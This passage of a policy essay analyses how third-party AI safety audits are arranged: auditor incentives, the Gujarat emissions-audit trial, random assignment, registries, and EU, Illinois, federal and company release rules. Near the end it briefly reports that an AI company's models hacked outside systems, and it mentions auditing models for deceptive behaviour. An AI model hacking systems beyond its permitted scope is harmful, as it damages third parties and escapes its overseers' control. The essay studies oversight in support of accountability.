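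The prospect of future access can influence an auditor even if a contract protects the current report. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes this criticism of AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, and adds that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An auditor who hopes to return next year or to work for the developer has an incentive to be lenient, which rules about fees will not remove.

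### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence that these arrangements change verdicts comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire and pay an auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made several changes:

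- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the technicians'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully only under the new one, so the problem was mainly their incentives, not their competence.

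The more honest audits also led plants to pollute less, with average emissions falling by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The trial introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Its numbers also don't apply to AI. Gujarat's auditors were inventing or adjusting readings on a large scale, and nobody has shown that AI auditors do anything similar. A technician can also return to the same chimney and measure almost the same quantity, but two competent auditors of an AI system may reach different verdicts for good reasons.

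### Random assignment and the shortage of auditors

Random assignment prevents a developer from choosing the auditors most likely to approve its system, and it lets strict auditors stay in business. Suppose six auditors each approve 90% of safe systems. Three are strict and approve 10% of unsafe systems, and three are lenient and approve 30%, so the average is 20%, as in the running example. If all three members of a panel must approve, an unsafe system passes 2.7% of the time when the developer picks the lenient auditors and 0.68% of the time when the panel is chosen at random.

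Choosing auditors by lottery is meant to take the choice away from the developer. The usual objection is that there are too few qualified auditors. If only three organisations can test a model for deceptive behaviour, drawing three at random always selects the same three, but the developer still doesn't choose them. The shortage is more serious when each of the three has time for only one developer, because some developers must then go without the auditors they need.

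Bot Mutiny reports that METR's November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or 27.5 weeks of one person's work. If five developers each needed three such assessments every quarter, the 60 assessments a year would require roughly 36 people working 46 weeks each. That covers only the speed-up of AI research, and ten subjects would require roughly 360 people. Such specialists are scarce, but there could be that many with enough money and time. Meanwhile, a regulator could assign less demanding jobs at random, such as reviewing a developer's test plan or checking whether it followed its own procedures. It could draw the auditors from a state register.

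Random assignment also brings in more auditors who are new to a company's systems. They work more slowly than auditors who know the systems well, and each one is another outsider with access to valuable secrets. Appointing auditors for two or three years would reduce both problems, provided the developer can't end the appointment early.

### Money and access

With pooled funding, each developer pays into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to its spending on computing, and the fund pays auditors the same fee whatever they find. This removes the financial temptation to please a client. It wouldn't have changed much for METR, which took no fee but still had to consider its relationships with developers. For such auditors, guaranteed access matters more than the source of their income. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for safeguards on both, including protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding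 that continues after unflattering findings. A contract could also guarantee access for a fixed period and require a developer that later excludes the auditor to explain why to a regulator.

Whoever runs the fund can also have a stake in the auditors' verdicts. A government that wants its country's developers to beat foreign competitors may prefer lenient auditors, and a board made up of developers would have the same conflict of interest as developers who hire their own auditors. The fund should at least publish how it chooses auditors and what it pays them.

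### Registering every audit

Registration deals directly with hidden verdicts and requires no additional auditors. Before an audit starts, the auditor publicly records the system it will examine, the audit's purpose and the reporting deadline. Medicine adopted this practice for clinical trials. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large American heart and lung trials. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became a requirement, showed a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Other practices changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

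A registered audit that never produces a verdict is evidence that the system is unsafe. Suppose one audit in ten ends early for harmless reasons, whether or not the system is safe, and developers suppress every objection. Then 19% of audits of safe systems and 82% of audits of unsafe ones will produce no verdict. If the developer and two auditors on the example panel approve a system, and a third, registered audit has no result, the chance that the system is unsafe is 2.1%. Without the register, the decision-maker would have put that chance at 0.5% and accepted the system. If the third audit ended for a harmless reason, the developer can ask for a replacement auditor, whose approval would bring the risk back to 0.5%.

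A developer could evade the register by labelling a trial run as consulting and registering an audit only if the trial goes well. The rule should therefore cover any outside test of a system that the developer later submits for approval, and auditors should have to declare any earlier work on that system.

### Publishing dissent and repeating audits

A register shows that a verdict is missing but not what the auditor found. The Forum wants companies to let evaluators say how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's staff. It would allow redactions only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and would limit the time for making them. Cotra goes further and argues that the evidence about risk should be public, because nobody can develop safety standards while relying on evaluators' opaque judgment. Publishing evidence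 makes the choice of auditor less important, since others can check the reasoning. But some evidence would help attackers or competitors if published, and the public still has to rely on somebody who has seen that evidence.

Repeating a random sample of audits is less informative for AI systems than it was for Gujarat's chimneys. In the running example's panel, a second auditor would object to about 12% of the systems that an honest first auditor had cleared, and to 17% if the first auditor had approved everything. Telling those rates apart reliably would take a few hundred repeat audits. The planted faults described earlier would much more quickly expose an auditor who approves everything, provided the regulator, not the developer, decides what the auditor examines.

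## How AI laws and company practice combine the verdicts

Existing laws contain few of the precautions that would stop a developer from picking lenient auditors or hiding their objections. Most leave the release decision to the developer, and the strictest also require the approval of one outside body. They differ in who assesses the system on the developer's behalf, who checks that assessment, what effect a negative outside verdict has, and what happens when auditors disagree. What the auditor is asked also matters, because a developer can comply with every rule and still release an unsafe system.

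### The European Union's two routes

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for *high-risk* systems, such as those that rank job applicants or identify people by their faces. These include requirements for risk management, training data, accuracy and human oversight. Article 43 gives developers two ways to show that a system meets them.

The first is *internal control*, in which the developer checks its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. No outsider gives a verdict before the system goes on sale, so this is the liberal rule, f(1,1). Internal control applies to seven of the eight areas of use on the Act's list, including employment, education and border control.

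The second route adds a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The notified body examines the documentation and must run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the developer's. If the system doesn't meet the requirements, the notified body refuses a certificate and gives detailed reasons, and the developer may not sell the system. Systems in the eighth area, biometrics, must take this route unless the developer has fully applied recognised standards, in which case it can choose either route. AI in products such as medical devices follows the rules for those products, which often require a notified body too.

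The second route is a consent rule for a group of two, f(2,1), which requires both members to say yes. At the running panel's error rates, the developer and one auditor would together clear 18 of every 100 unsafe systems. About 2.2% of the systems they cleared would be unsafe, more than twice the 1% limit.

The Act makes it harder for a developer to try one notified body after another until one approves its system. A developer must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell one another about refusals. If a developer could quietly take a refused system to a second body with the same error rates, an unsafe system's chance of getting a certificate would rise from 20% to 36%. But the developer usually chooses the notified body, so it can still pick the one it expects to be most lenient. The main exception is biometric systems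 for the police, immigration authorities or EU institutions, which a public authority assesses.

Neither route is compulsory yet. The Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, the requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products.

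The EU's AI Act treats a frontier model as a general-purpose model, not usually as a high-risk system in itself, and general-purpose models need no approval before release. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must evaluate and reduce that risk. The European Commission can later ask the developer to restrict or withdraw such a model, and can fine the developer if it doesn't comply. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 asks developers to have outside evaluators test these models in most cases, but the developer still judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

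### State laws in America

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The state's House voted 110 to 0 for the law, Senate Bill 315 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. From January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year.

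The auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls. The Act requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the developer writes the framework and sets its danger thresholds. If a framework classifies a model as dangerous only when it can design a pathogen without human help, a developer could follow the framework faithfully, pass the audit, and release a model that greatly helps a novice design one.

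Auditing compliance still has advantages. Auditors can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised much more easily than whether a model is safe, so two competent auditors should disagree less often. Such an audit could also expose a company that ignored its own safety team.

A negative report does not block deployment. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered. In the earlier example of a release worth $1 billion, the expected penalty had to exceed $8 million to make lying unprofitable, even under the strictest rule. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than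 the fines.

The audit also comes too late to affect most releases. Before deploying a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. The yearly audit may come months later and cover several models at once. Illinois therefore applies the liberal rule at the time of release, and publicity comes afterward.

The law forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other or to agree on payment that depends on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the requirement begins. This is sensible for a company that wants to find its own mistakes, but it would also show the company how strict an auditor is before it hires one for the official audit. Latham & Watkins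 expect few candidates to qualify, since financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

California and Virginia have started with measures on auditors, which Transparency Coalition describes in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The group advised on some of these measures. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for auditors. The state's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

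These three measures cover who may audit, not whether a developer may release a system after a bad audit. Auditors could be randomly assigned from the California register, though AB 1405 does not itself assign them. Licensing may also lead people to expect more than auditors can deliver. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. A state can check an auditor's qualifications and conflicts of interest long before it can measure how many dangerous models the auditor would miss.

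### The federal government

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. AGORA's summary of the order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), lists classified benchmarking of AI models among its measures. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that the government can access top models for up to 30 days before release, and that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

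Formally, the government only advises, but ten days after the order the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's title reflects the view that this amounts to licensing in practice. In terms of the consent rules, a developer's approval was no longer enough, because the government had shown that it could overrule the developer.

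Nobody outside the process can say what result would lead to such a veto. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and other advocates wrote to the President asking him to publish the testing framework. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. The administration could publish the general rule for acting on results and still keep the test questions secret, which may be necessary because the tests would lose their value if developers could train for them. Without that rule, a company can't tell whether one bad result means refusal, more tests or a private warning.

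The White House took a softer approach on 29 September, when Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on what the administration now calls "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The text quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) commits each company to four layers of control:

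1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the controls teams and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

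The outside auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", which does not establish that the system is fit to release. A monitoring program designed to catch 95% of attacks could work as intended and still miss enough of them to cause a disaster. The accord asks for one outside auditor, and none of the quoted commitments makes that auditor's approval a condition of release. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as industry self-regulation and reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

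Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't specify who may assess a company, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain customers if the accord required them. But the quoted text supports her complaint, since it calls the auditor independent without saying what would disqualify one. In her example, an evaluator finds a serious vulnerability and the developer disputes it. Desai wants the evaluator to be free to stand by the finding, but would let the developer decide whether to restrict the release.

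Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of them law, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do.

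A power to block and a requirement for approval give different results only when the regulator doesn't reach a verdict in time. Suppose a regulator is as accurate as one auditor on the running panel, but can examine only half of all systems before their planned release. If it has only a power to block, the other half are released on the developer's self-assessment alone, and 54 unsafe systems in every 1,000 reach the public. If the law requires approval, only nine do, but about 446 safe systems that the developer wants to release have to wait. The choice between these bills depends partly on how many examiners the government can hire.

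### Who decides inside the companies

Where the law leaves the decision to the developer, the company's own safety framework determines who makes it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The advisory group may ask outside experts for an opinion, which it considers along with the other evidence.

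Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, with feedback from inside and outside the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework gives the decision to an internal governance body. When a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, that body must find the safety case adequate before general release.

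All three frameworks are versions of the liberal rule with advice, and none gives an outside auditor a veto or a fixed number of votes. Anthropic's response to Apollo Research's objection to the early version of Claude Opus 4 also fits this rule.

Advice can still prevent accidents if a company listens to it. In the running example, the developer on its own would release 90 of every 100 unsafe systems. If it cancelled half of the releases that a majority of the auditors objected to, it would release about 50 of those unsafe systems and hold back only about 12 of the 891 safe systems it would otherwise release. But outsiders can't count on the company to listen, especially when it is in a hurry.

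A company may also ignore its own experts. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In such cases, the official self-assessment is management's opinion, given after the people who know the system best have already objected. An outside auditor who can read the internal warnings would be much better placed to judge the system than one who sees only the final report.

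### AI Assurance Levels

A published verdict seldom shows how easily the developer could have misled the auditor. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to provide this information. The levels rank audits by how little the auditor has to take on trust. A level 1 audit is limited in time, level 2 gives the auditor more access to non-public information, and levels 3 and 4 move towards continuous verification.

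A level describes the strength of an audit, whatever its result, so an auditor at level 4 might still find a system dangerous. Someone combining verdicts can give an approval more or less weight depending on the level.

In the earlier example of three auditors with a shared blind spot, replacing one with an auditor who erred independently brought the risk below the 1% limit. If the blind spot comes from evidence the developer withholds, an auditor the developer can't deceive could have the same effect.

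Legal requirements for access don't guarantee any particular level. The Illinois auditor may read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the review to take place on its premises. Two audits under the same law could therefore deserve very different amounts of trust. If each report stated its level, a reader could at least see the difference.

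### When the auditors disagree

The table sets out the answers to the four questions.

| Arrangement | Who self-assesses | Who checks, and what | Negative outside verdict | If auditors disagree | Nearest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, internal control | Developer | Nobody before sale | None before sale; authorities can act later | Does not arise before sale | Liberal rule |
| EU, notified body | Developer | One notified body: the system and the developer's quality management | Blocks sale | Only one body assesses the application | Developer plus one auditor |
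| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developer | Outside evaluators under the voluntary code: the model's risks | Advises; the Commission can act later | No counting rule | Liberal rule with advice |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | One auditor a year: the developer's compliance | Developer must publish it, with redactions; fines possible | No counting rule | Liberal rule with publicity |
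| California SB 813 and AB 1405, Virginia HB 797 | Not covered | Standards, registration or study of auditors | No effect on release specified | No counting rule | None |
| June 2026 executive order | Developer | Government: the model's capabilities | Advises on paper; export controls have blocked models | Framework not public | Liberal rule on paper, government veto in practice |
| White House accord | Developer | Internal team and one outside auditor: the developer's controls | Goes to a board committee | No counting rule | Liberal rule with advice |
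| Pending federal bills | Developer | Government regulator: the model's dangers | Could block release | Regulator decides | Developer plus regulator |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks | Company staff | Internal reviewers, sometimes outsiders: the model's risks | Advises | Company decides | Liberal rule with advice |

None of the published rules in the table specifies how many approvals are enough when several auditors disagree, or how to weight their verdicts. The federal testing framework might, but the administration hasn't published it. Most of the arrangements avoid the problem by using only one auditor or by treating all outside opinions as advice.

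The EU has a related procedure for disagreements between national authorities. If one country's authority restricts a high-risk AI system, other countries' authorities have three months to object. The Commission then decides whether the restriction was justified. If it was, the other countries must also act against the system, and if not, the first country must lift its restriction. Having one body decide, instead of counting votes, makes sense when that body can investigate the reasons for the disagreement. However, the procedure applies only after a system is on the market, and it resolves disagreements between authorities rather than auditors.

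The Act also requires a procedure for appealing against notified bodies' decisions. Developers have reason to appeal against refusals but not approvals, so mistaken refusals are more likely to be reviewed than mistaken approvals. A decision-maker who fears mistaken approvals most would want the opposite.

The missing rule would have to settle cases like the opening example, in which two auditors and the developer approve deployment, one auditor objects, and the chance that the system is unsafe is 3.8%. The developer may release the system under the companies' frameworks and in Illinois. If it hired one of the two approving auditors for its yearly audit in Illinois, the state would receive a favourable report and might never learn of the third auditor's objection. Under the EU's stricter route, the result depends on which of the three auditors is the notified body. A developer that chose at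 random would have a two-in-three chance of getting its certificate, and one that knew the auditors well could make sure to pick one that would approve.
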